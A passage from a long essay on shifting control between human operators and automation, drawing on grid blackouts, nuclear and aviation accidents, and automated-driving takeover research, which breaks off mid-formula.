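On a grid, handover latency therefore includes the time equipment needs to respond to an order. Someone had to order that plant by about 11:00 for it to be ready by 12:32. The voltage had begun to vary significantly at 10:30, so a rule that gave operators extra reserves on such a morning could have worked in time. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power control could have prevented the cascade, but this one plant might not have been enough.

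The companies disagree about who is to blame for the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that some power plants had not absorbed as much reactive power as the rules required, and that reactors could not make up for the missing automatic control. Bialek agrees that conventional plants underperformed, but also thinks Spain expanded renewable energy without sufficiently adapting how it ran its grid. Spain's regulator opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and the large power companies in April 2026. Neither account suggests that operators could have stopped the cascade by hand.

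The panel recommended connecting reactors automatically and updating the defence plans to handle fast changes in voltage. Spain has already changed its rules on voltage control. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) reports that, according to the chair of Red Eléctrica's parent company, plants with a capacity of 14.5 gigawatts, including 6 gigawatts of renewables, could adjust to a voltage target by May 2026. The operator chooses the target and the plant's equipment keeps the voltage near it, so machines make more of the decisions while people still control the goal.

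Operators also need to know when a grid is close to such a cascade. Albustami and Taha developed a program that calculates whether each event that might happen next, such as the loss of a plant, would push any relay past its limit before voltage controls could respond. It then looks for the cheapest fast action that would prevent this. In tests on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the program flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the time the relays allowed. The program could warn operators early enough to add reserves. These results depend on accurate data about relays and small power plants, and Spain's data were incomplete.

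Two smaller European blackouts in the following months support the panel's concern about automatic defences. ENTSO-E (2026) found that operating the grid above its voltage limit caused a blackout in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025. On 4 July, part of the Czech grid was cut off with far too little generation to meet its demand. Automatic load shedding could not prevent that area's immediate collapse, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

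### Texas, 2021

Operators in Texas had minutes to act during the winter storm of February 2021, and they prevented a total blackout. The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, has limited connections to neighbouring grids, so it could not rely on them to steady its frequency. Shortly after midnight on 15 February, power plants were failing in the cold faster than ERCOT could replace their output.

ERCOT's emergency rules gave staff more powers as reserves shrank. ERCOT declared the first emergency level at 12:15 am, when reserves fell below 2,300 MW, and the second at 1:07. At 1:20, with reserves below 1,430 MW, it declared the third and ordered local grid companies to disconnect 1,000 MW of demand. Another 1,000 MW followed at 1:45. Between 1:44 and 1:49, five more generators with a combined output of 1,712 MW failed or stopped producing.

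The operators ordered another 3,000 MW of load shedding at 1:50. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on relays that protect generators from damage. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, possibly blacking out the whole grid. The operators ordered 3,500 MW more at 1:55. The frequency rose above 59.4 Hz after four minutes and 23 seconds, with about half the allotted time left. A final order of 2,000 MW at 2:00 brought the total to 10,500 MW, and the frequency soon returned to normal.

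The operators filled a gap in the automatic protection because they could order load shedding at any frequency. Most of the automatic load shedding would have begun only at 59.3 Hz, and the lowest recorded frequency was 59.304 Hz. If the frequency had settled at 59.35 Hz, it could have been too high to trigger automatic load shedding but low enough to disconnect the generators nine minutes later. FERC and NERC also warn that a sudden automatic cut might have caused excess voltage in some areas or pushed the frequency too high.

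This success gives the scaling rule some support, but it did not depend on knowledge that only people had. The operators used measurements that a program could also have read, and an engineer could have added another automatic threshold. The operators also had more than an hour of escalating warnings and, like the exchange staff waiting for the trading halts of March 2020, already knew what action to take.

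Human control did not make load shedding safe either. By that evening ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW of cuts, so much that local companies had trouble rotating the outages among neighbourhoods. Some companies had to disconnect circuits meant for automatic load shedding, which weakened the protection against a further sudden drop. Other cuts affected facilities that produced gas for power plants, because most of these facilities were not on the lists of customers to protect. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the storm, and at least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages.

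### The Ohio control room, 2003

The operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had much more time on 14 August 2003, but they did not know they needed to act. That afternoon a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It affected about 50 million people, and some areas had no power for four days.

FirstEnergy's computer systems, including its alarm system, began to fail at 2:14 pm. BTW Media, summarising the official investigation, notes that the grid was still within its limits shortly before 3:05, when the first major line failed after touching a tree. Two more major lines failed over the next 40 minutes or so. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), another important line, Sammis-Star, disconnected at 4:05:57. The cascade then spread across the region and by 4:12 had split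 the grid into several separate areas.

The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that, for an hour after the first major line failure, FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. Texas operators used the same remedy 18 years later, with far less time to act. But FirstEnergy's control room staff did not understand how weak their grid had become. They did not know that the alarm system had stopped working, so they took the absence of alarms as a sign that the lines were in order. Neighbouring operators phoned to report trouble, but the staff still did not cut demand.

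NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, including poor control of trees near power lines. Better maintenance could have prevented the line failures, and a working alarm could have made them easier to contain, so the software was only part of the problem. The case also exposes a weakness in the scaling rule, because if human authority rises only when an alarm arrives, a broken alarm has the same effect as calm conditions. Any such trigger should therefore include an automatic check that the alarm system is working.

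### A law with five states

European law already changes who controls a grid as conditions worsen. Regulation 2017/1485, which governs the operation of transmission grids, defines five system states:

- **Normal:** voltage, power flows and frequency are within their limits, and the grid could withstand any failure on a prepared list.
- **Alert:** the grid is still within its voltage and power-flow limits, but reserves have shrunk, the frequency has drifted, or one of the listed failures would breach a limit.
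- **Emergency:** the grid has breached a limit, or its operator has activated part of the defence plan.
- **Blackout:** the grid has lost more than half its demand, or has had no voltage for at least three minutes.
- **Restoration:** the operator has begun to bring back power under a prepared plan.

Each country's grid operator classifies the state of its own grid. As conditions worsen, it gains authority over power plants, local grid companies and large customers. Under a companion law, Regulation 2017/2196, it can order manual disconnections in an emergency and, under strict conditions, suspend parts of the electricity market. This law mainly moves authority from many separate companies to one control room, which can coordinate them. It also allows relays to disconnect customers without human approval. So in the European system, human authority increases with volatility for slow decisions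 and decreases for fast ones.

The triggers also have limits. A failure of essential control-room tools lasting more than 30 minutes counts as an emergency too, which might have covered FirstEnergy's alarm failure if anyone had noticed it. A grid operator must check the effects of possible failures at least every 15 minutes, and EPRI notes that automated tools typically do this every five or ten minutes or when an event triggers them. Both intervals are longer than the final stage of the Iberian blackout. The voltage on Spain's main transmission network was below its upper limit of 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, and complete collapse came six seconds later. A formal change of state at that moment would have left people no time to use the powers it gave them.

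The regulation also requires an investigation after a blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the resulting expert panel, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, two countries the blackout had not affected. At this stage people had ten months to exercise their judgement, and they made recommendations for settings and equipment that must act in seconds.

### The 30-minute rule and Three Mile Island

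Nuclear engineers divide control between automatic systems and operators by time. Under the "30-minute rule", a design practice in Germany and several other countries, safety systems must be able to handle the first half hour of an accident without operator action. The period varies by country and reactor design. A reactor can stop its nuclear reaction in seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterward, so shutdown is a safe holding state only while the cooling works.

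The rule gives operators time to find out what has happened, as does Bainbridge's advice on automatic shutdown. But a system that needs no human action for 30 minutes may still allow operators to intervene during that time, and intervening early can do harm.

At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened and then failed to close, so the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. About two minutes into the accident, an emergency system automatically began pumping water into the reactor. Within a few minutes, the operators sharply reduced the flow.

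The operators cut back the emergency cooling because an instrument showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. Their training had warned them not to let this tank fill completely. But steam was forming in the reactor, so a high level in the tank did not mean that water covered the fuel. The fuel overheated, and about half of it melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the emergency cooling had stayed on in the early stages.

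The Three Mile Island accident is a serious objection to giving people more authority whenever conditions become abnormal. The operators had no better information about the danger to the fuel than the machine had, and their training led them to trust a misleading instrument. More than a hundred alarms in the early minutes made the situation harder to understand. A similar valve failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977 had also led operators to reduce the emergency water supply. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no comparable damage, but the lesson did not reach the staff at Three Mile Island.

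The operators still needed the power to intervene, because the automatic systems did not stop the leak. More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor who had recently arrived suggested closing a second valve in the same line, which stopped the loss of water. The supervisor had looked at the problem afresh and had time to think about it. Soon after the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators of similar reactors to keep emergency injection running until specified readings showed it was safe to stop. Operators could still turn it off, but they needed better evidence first.

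In a later review for the same commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation, a more flexible arrangement, generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that it also helps people notice when automation has failed. These systems often add automation when workload rises, so their benefits do not support taking tasks away from machines at busy moments.

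### AI agents that warn grid operators

An AI agent working alongside grid operators would need to recognise when it is likely to fail and warn them early enough to act. The French grid operator RTE has included this problem in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Competitors submit agents that run a simulated grid in five-minute steps, mainly by changing line connections and power plant output. An agent fails if overloaded lines disconnect and the grid collapses.

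In the 2021 competition, agents also had to warn a simulated operator when they predicted that they would be unable to manage the grid. Each alarm used up part of a budget that represented the operator's attention, and the budget recovered slowly, so an agent could not sound the alarm at every step. The score combined the cost of running the grid with the quality of the alarms. An alarm before a collapse earned credit if it came early enough to be useful but not too early to be informative about the coming failure, and it earned more if it identified the right part of the grid.

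The penalties determine how cautious such an agent should be. Suppose an agent gains 2 points for warning of a collapse that occurs, loses 10 for a collapse without a warning, loses 1 for a false alarm, and gains 1 for correctly staying silent. If *p* is the probability of collapse, an alarm is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, and silence is worth −10*p* + (1 − *p*). The alarm is better when *p* is above one in seven. At that threshold, six alarms in seven would be false. If the agent can send only a limited number of alarms, it should wait for stronger evidence, because an alarm sent now might leave none for a more dangerous hour.

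This trigger is more useful than volatility alone because the agent estimates whether it can handle the conditions, however turbulent they are. It also penalises alarms that waste human attention. But no real operators took over after an alarm in the simulation, so a good score showed that an agent could predict its failures, not that a person would have prevented them. The agent's estimate may also be least reliable after a regime shift. If it was trained in a simulator without voltage cascades like Spain's, it could overestimate its ability to handle one and raise no alarm, just as FirstEnergy's alarm system raised none.

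AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project that began in 2023, studies the human side of this arrangement for power grids, railways and air traffic. It considers AI that only advises an operator, AI that makes decisions jointly with the operator, and AI that acts by itself under human supervision. All three suit decisions that people may have minutes or longer to make, such as rerouting power around an overloaded line. In a cascade like Spain's, the agent and the operator would both have to finish their work before the relays began to act.

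## Airliner autopilots that hand control back to the pilots

The agents in the French grid competition lost points if they failed without warning, but an airliner's autopilot often disconnects without warning when the measurements it depends on become unreliable. The pilots then have to fly by hand immediately. This is a form of the scaling rule, since people gain authority when conditions leave the range that the automation can handle. Aviation also uses the inverse rule, in systems that overrule people or take control from them in the last seconds before a collision.

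### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board crashed into the Atlantic. Search teams recovered its flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later. The final report by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight second by second.

Around 2:00 the captain left the cockpit for a planned rest, and two co-pilots took over, with the less experienced one flying. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in a region of storm clouds, though the turbulence was light. Ice crystals then blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The computers detected that the airspeed measurements disagreed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control.

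The aircraft's response to the pilots' sidesticks changed too. Airbus calls each set of rules for this response a control law. In normal law, the computers keep the aircraft within safe limits even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. One of these limits prevents a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Without reliable airspeeds, the system switched to a version of alternate law that lacked this protection. The co-pilots had therefore gained authority, because they had to fly the aircraft themselves and the computers would no longer stop them from stalling it.

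| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other pilot says they have lost the airspeeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand display shows the correct airspeed again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
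| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

The pilot's inputs sent the aircraft into a climb of up to 7,000 feet a minute, which slowed it down. When the stall warning began, he applied full thrust but kept raising the nose when he needed to lower it. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then fell. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall, and everyone on board died.

The crew had much less than four minutes to save the aircraft. Less than a minute after the handover, it left the range of conditions in which it could fly. The BEA thought that by about 2:12 only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered it. By then the captain, who had the most command experience, had been back for less than half a minute and had not seen how the trouble began.

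### Why the pilots could not use their authority

At the handover, the computers had already detected the conflict between the airspeeds, but no message on the cockpit displays identified it. The messages listed its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. One gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have made the pilots fear that they were flying too fast. The scaling rule assumes that people contribute knowledge the machine lacks, but here the pilots first had to discover a conflict that the computers had already detected.

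Other signals made this harder. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes indicated that the nose should be higher. The stall warning itself was misleading for part of the fall. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its readings of the wing's angle to the air as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling up, which silenced the warning but was the wrong action.

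BEA considered the pilots' surprise normal for any crew. It attributed the pilot's excessive first movements to startle, the unfamiliar control law and a lack of practice. Neither co-pilot had trained in manual flight at high altitude. Both had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but that exercise produced none of the messages that filled the display that night. Their stall exercises took place at low altitude, and they knew the warning was coming. Bainbridge's irony applies closely, because years of reliable automation had left the pilots little chance to practise the task they suddenly had to perform.

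The accident doesn't prove that such handovers usually fail. In the incidents known before the accident, no crew that lost its airspeed readings at cruising altitude strayed far from its flight path, although those crews too generally did not apply the official procedure. An aircraft in level cruise stays safe for a while if its pitch and thrust remain about the same. In another design, the automation could hold both steady for a minute while the crew works out what has happened. That would be close to a safe holding state, though turbulence or a second failure could make it unsafe.

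The left-hand airspeed was wrong for only 29 seconds, but the autopilot also could not re-engage until a pilot pressed a button. The flight director did come back by itself, and BEA thinks its bars may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. Automation that returns without a clear announcement can add to the confusion, so a rule for moving authority has to cover the return to automation as carefully as the handover.

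### Experiments on fading skills and surprise

Five years after the accident, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, and an assistant in the other seat did routine tasks but offered no advice.

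The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, though only two ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying. Without the navigation computer, seven of the 16 missed an important point on the approach by a wide margin, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

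The researchers also blocked the simulated airspeed system and turned off the messages that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed it. But 15 also let the aircraft get slow enough to trigger the stall warning. Half the pilots had at most two warnings, and the others had between four and 13. Fourteen pilots responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, which the Air France co-pilot had not done, but only five added thrust.

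Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with about 7% when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more had more stall warnings in the airspeed test, with a correlation of 0.76. With 16 pilots, that correlation is only suggestive, and it can't establish that automation caused the difference. The study also hadn't tested the same pilots earlier, so it measured how well they performed but not how much skill they had lost.

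A fault is harder to handle when it is unexpected. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, gave 20 pilots the same simulated stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Half got the unannounced stall first. To make it a surprise, the researchers told the pilots they had moved on to an exercise about illusions of motion and asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. While the pilots were looking away, a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

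| | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Pilots who correctly began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pilots who disengaged automatic thrust early enough | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Some of the two-second delay probably came from the pilots looking away. Distraction is less likely to explain their later errors, because by then they were attending to the stall. They had also practised eight recoveries, including four from stalls, shortly before the test, so a crew that last practised months ago would probably do worse. All 20 pilots still recovered the aircraft safely in both conditions, so surprise made their responses slower and less orderly but not ineffective.

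Surprise and startle may do different kinds of harm. Surprise is a mismatch between an event and what a person expected, while startle is a physical and emotional reaction to something sudden and threatening. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, put 26 pilots through eight simulated flights, whose events included a normal landing, a lightning strike and shifting cargo. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and had to click once for odd numbers and twice for even ones.

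Chen and colleagues found that pilots who reported more startle answered more slowly, but they found no significant link between surprise and response time. This does not refute the earlier experiment. The unexpected stall in that experiment also raised the pilots' ratings of startle, from 1.2 to 4.3 out of 10, so startle may explain part of the stall's effect. In addition, the clicking task measured spare mental capacity, not flying. If startle is the main problem, a loud alarm at handover could slow the pilots' response.

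Whether more practice helps seems to depend on what pilots practise. In the 747 study, pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument faults did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few faults. PsyPost reports another experiment by Landman's group, in which 20 pilots learned to fly manoeuvres in an unfamiliar aircraft. Those who had trained in a less predictable way used the throttle and managed their airspeed better in a surprise test. An airline that relies on the scaling rule should therefore vary its drills, because predictable ones leave out the surprise that causes much of the difficulty in a real handover.

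### Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX

Pilots need the power to override automation because it sometimes keeps acting on false data. On 7 October 2008, another Airbus A330, Qantas flight 72, was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send wrong values. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain flew by hand. About two minutes later, a false reading that indicated an approaching stall led the flight control computers to push the nose down. Passengers and crew without seat belts hit the ceiling. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. A second, smaller dive followed less than three minutes after the first.

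The two dives injured more than 100 people, but nobody died. Each dive ended partly because the captain reacted quickly and partly because the false commands were brief. The crew's judgement mattered more over the next three-quarters of an hour, when they could not tell whether the aircraft would dive again. They chose to divert to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, and land by hand. After the second dive, the control system had dropped to alternate law, which removed the protection that had caused the trouble. On the Air France flight, the same change removed a useful protection. Whether people are safer with less automation therefore depends on which part has failed. The Qantas crew also had time to manage without the lost automation.

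The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft also had an override, but it was hard to use in time. A program called MCAS automatically lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors, so it had no way to detect a false reading and give up control. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

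Two switches in the cockpit could have cut power to the motor that MCAS used. The day before, a different crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit had used them to save the same aircraft. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the false reading also set off several other warnings that divided the pilots' attention. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

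After that crash, Boeing and the US regulator reminded pilots of the switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them in March 2019, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the hand wheel that would have corrected the tail's position. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Handover latency here included the physical effort of the correction, much as it included the warm-up time of power plants in Spain.

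Boeing's redesign of MCAS follows the fixed rule, because it preserves the pilots' power to overrule the program on every flight, whatever the conditions. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each event, and it cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. These limits also give the pilots more time, because a single push that a pilot can hold against is much less urgent than one that keeps returning.

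### When the machine has priority

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS does not move the controls, so the pilots have to carry out the instruction. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, notes that the instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and that pilots should respond within five seconds.

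On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger aircraft and a cargo aircraft approached each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Their onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the cargo aircraft's system issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

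ICAO then clarified in 2003 that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The case for this rule depends on information as well as speed. The two TCAS units had coordinated opposite manoeuvres, and the controller did not know what they had instructed. Overruling one of two coordinated instructions can cause the collision that they would have prevented together. Controllers keep their ordinary authority until the last half minute, so TCAS takes priority only when there is no time to consult.

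Some systems go further and move the controls. Since 2014, US F-16 fighters have had one that steers the aircraft away from the ground when the pilot does not respond. It has saved more than ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness in a tight turn. An unconscious pilot is the clearest case for the inverse rule, because he or she has no knowledge to contribute. The system intervenes as late as it safely can, because pilots who often fly low on purpose would soon switch off a device that interrupted them.

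A machine can also complete an action that a pilot has begun. In 1995 a Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its crew responded to a ground warning with full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. Hardly any pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together, so the computer could infer the crew's intention with little risk of error. The pilots would still have made the decision to climb, without having to remember the speed brakes.

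Laboratory evidence on who should call for such help is mixed. In experiments that Inagaki describes, Hancock and colleagues found that people doing several tasks managed one more efficiently when they could decide when to automate another. Harris and colleagues found that this advantage could disappear when the workload rose abruptly, and that tired people were less likely to turn on automation even when they were supposed to. Waiting for a pilot to ask is therefore a poor way to trigger help in a sudden emergency.

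Emergency autoland, which the US company Garmin developed for small aircraft, can engage itself if the pilot appears incapacitated, or a passenger can turn it on by pressing a button. It then chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engines. Its first real use was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

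According to the operator, the pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained able to fly. They could have turned the system off, but they left it on because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure. These conditions were turbulent by most definitions, and the crew responded by giving the machine more control while keeping the right to stop it. The operator also pointed out that the pilots could not hand over only part of the flying to the system. One landing is little evidence of how often autoland will succeed, but it shows that people can use their authority well by choosing not to intervene.

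### The decision to abort a take-off

Designers have to choose when authority should pass from person to machine. Inagaki published the take-off model in 2000, when unnecessary or late aborts were causing aircraft to run off runways every year. In the model, the decision to abort stays with the pilot well below the decision speed, V1, and can pass to the computer very near V1.

A simplified calculation shows why the answer changes with speed. Suppose a computer aborts the take-off at every alert below V1. If a share *q* of alerts is false and an unnecessary abort causes a loss *A*, the computer's average loss is *qA*. If a pilot recognises every false alert but hesitates with probability *h*, and a late decision causes a loss *L*, the pilot's average loss is *hL*. The computer should therefore decide when *hL* is greater than *qA*.

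Suppose 30% of alerts are false and the pilot hesitates one time in ten. Early in the take-off run, an unnecessary abort might do 10 units of harm and a late decision only 5, since plenty of runway remains. The average harm is then 3 units if the computer decides and 0.5 if the pilot does, so the pilot should decide. Close to V1, an unnecessary abort might do 20 units of harm, but a late one could take the aircraft off the end of the runway and do 100. The average harm rises to 6 units for the computer and 10 for the pilot, so the computer should decide. The pilot's hesitation now does much more harm, although the pilot is as skilled as a few seconds earlier. The usual "Engine failure" message makes errors more likely, because the correct response is to abort before V1 but continue the take-off after it.

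Volatility can shift this calculation in either direction. Bad weather or a flock of birds could cause more false alerts, which raises *q* and favours the pilot, but it could also make the pilot hesitate more often, which raises *h* and favours the computer. The scaling rule is right if the first effect is larger, and the inverse rule is right if the second is. The time left before V1 is a better guide than volatility because it directly changes how much harm a late decision would do. It is also a good trigger for moving authority, because the aircraft measures its speed continuously and the crew calculates V1 before take-off. The pilots could therefore know in advance when authority would move, whereas the Air France crew had no such notice.

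The result depends on estimates that are hard to make, especially of how often a trained pilot would hesitate. It also assumes that the computer works, which is hard to take for granted after the 737 MAX accidents. Inagaki and Sheridan later applied similar reasoning to automatic braking in cars. Drivers have far less training than airline pilots and may have only a few seconds between a warning and a crash.

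## Self-driving cars: takeover requests and remote help

Self-driving cars can call on people in two ways. A car with someone in the driver's seat can ask that person to take over, usually within seconds. A robotaxi without a driver can send a question to a remote helper, who may be in another country. Both arrangements follow the scaling rule, because people make more of the decisions when conditions become too difficult for the car. But the driver may be watching a film when the request comes, and the remote helper may be busy with other cars.

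### Ten seconds' notice

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels. At level 2, the driver has to watch the road constantly. At level 3, the driver may do something else but has to take over on request. Robotaxis are level 4, where the car must be able to keep itself safe without a driver.

The main international rule on takeover requests is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate for long periods on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h. United Nations records list 57 parties to it.

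A car under this regulation has to request a takeover as soon as it detects a situation it cannot manage, such as bad weather, roadworks or missing lane markings, and it keeps driving in the meantime. After four seconds at most, the warning has to become stronger and include a vibration or something similar. If the driver still does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must wait until at least ten seconds after the request began, unless it has a serious fault. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about another 160 metres to stop at the regulation's normal braking limit.

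The Air France crew had no such interval, because their autopilot disconnected at once. But the ten seconds are only the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to take over, and the hazard may be closer than that. If a car at 130 km/h first detects a fallen load 100 metres ahead, it has less than three seconds and must brake or swerve by itself. Stopping may also not be a safe holding state on a motorway. A car that can change lanes may reach the hard shoulder, but one that cannot will stop in its own lane with its hazard lights on.

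The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver. The car must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, and must give a warning if it cannot confirm that the driver is available. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the system may switch off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver can also override the system by steering or braking firmly enough.

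The car may, however, reduce or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching off automated driving during an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation therefore applies the scaling rule when the driver has seconds to react and the inverse rule when there is less time.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators. Researchers measured the time from the takeover request, or from the event that called for action, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry.

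| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover in the same experiment | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each come from five studies or fewer. The effect of practice is better supported, and it is a problem for real cars because their owners may go months between takeover requests. Zhang and colleagues also found that the average and the spread of takeover times rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the typical driver slow some drivers much more, so a fixed time allowance is likely to be too short for more people when driving is difficult.

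*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a newer review of 100 papers, looked at how much time drivers should get. The experiments it compares recommended between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, drivers needed 2.65 seconds to act, and the recommended time left another 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre safely. This average total of 8.65 seconds is a little less than the UN's ten, but slow drivers need more. If the request comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

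The review also warns that simulators and real cars can give different results. Liang and colleagues calculated that 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers took an average of only 1.14 seconds. Test drivers may be more alert than a car's eventual owners, so ordinary drivers would probably take longer.

These times all end with the driver's first action, which may be the wrong one. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to study both how fast and how well drivers took over. The 57 drivers did memory tasks while the car drove itself along a motorway at up to 100 km/h. The car asked them to take over seven seconds before it would have hit a crash ahead, and they had to change lanes. Across 466 takeovers, drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster. How well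 they carried out the manoeuvre depended more on spare mental capacity, meaning how far their abilities exceeded the demands of the task. Heavy traffic could therefore worsen the manoeuvre even when the driver reacts quickly.

Other researchers have seen takeovers go wrong even when the driver responded promptly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. It also cites researchers who think that in some situations the car should stop without requesting a takeover. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), an experiment on alerts that combine smell and sound, calls takeover time "informative but incomplete" because a takeover can start promptly and still go wrong.

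A late takeover request can leave even a skilled driver without enough time to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars reached the limits of their abilities and drifted out of their lanes, issuing takeover requests only about half a second beforehand. Few of the drivers in Zhang's experiments could have responded in that time.

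### A warning or automatic braking

When seconds are short, a car can warn the driver or brake by itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared the two with a simple model. The car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. The computer has to detect the hazard and also detect that the driver is doing nothing. A warning then works only if the driver responds to it:

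P(warning prevents accident) = P(hazard detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

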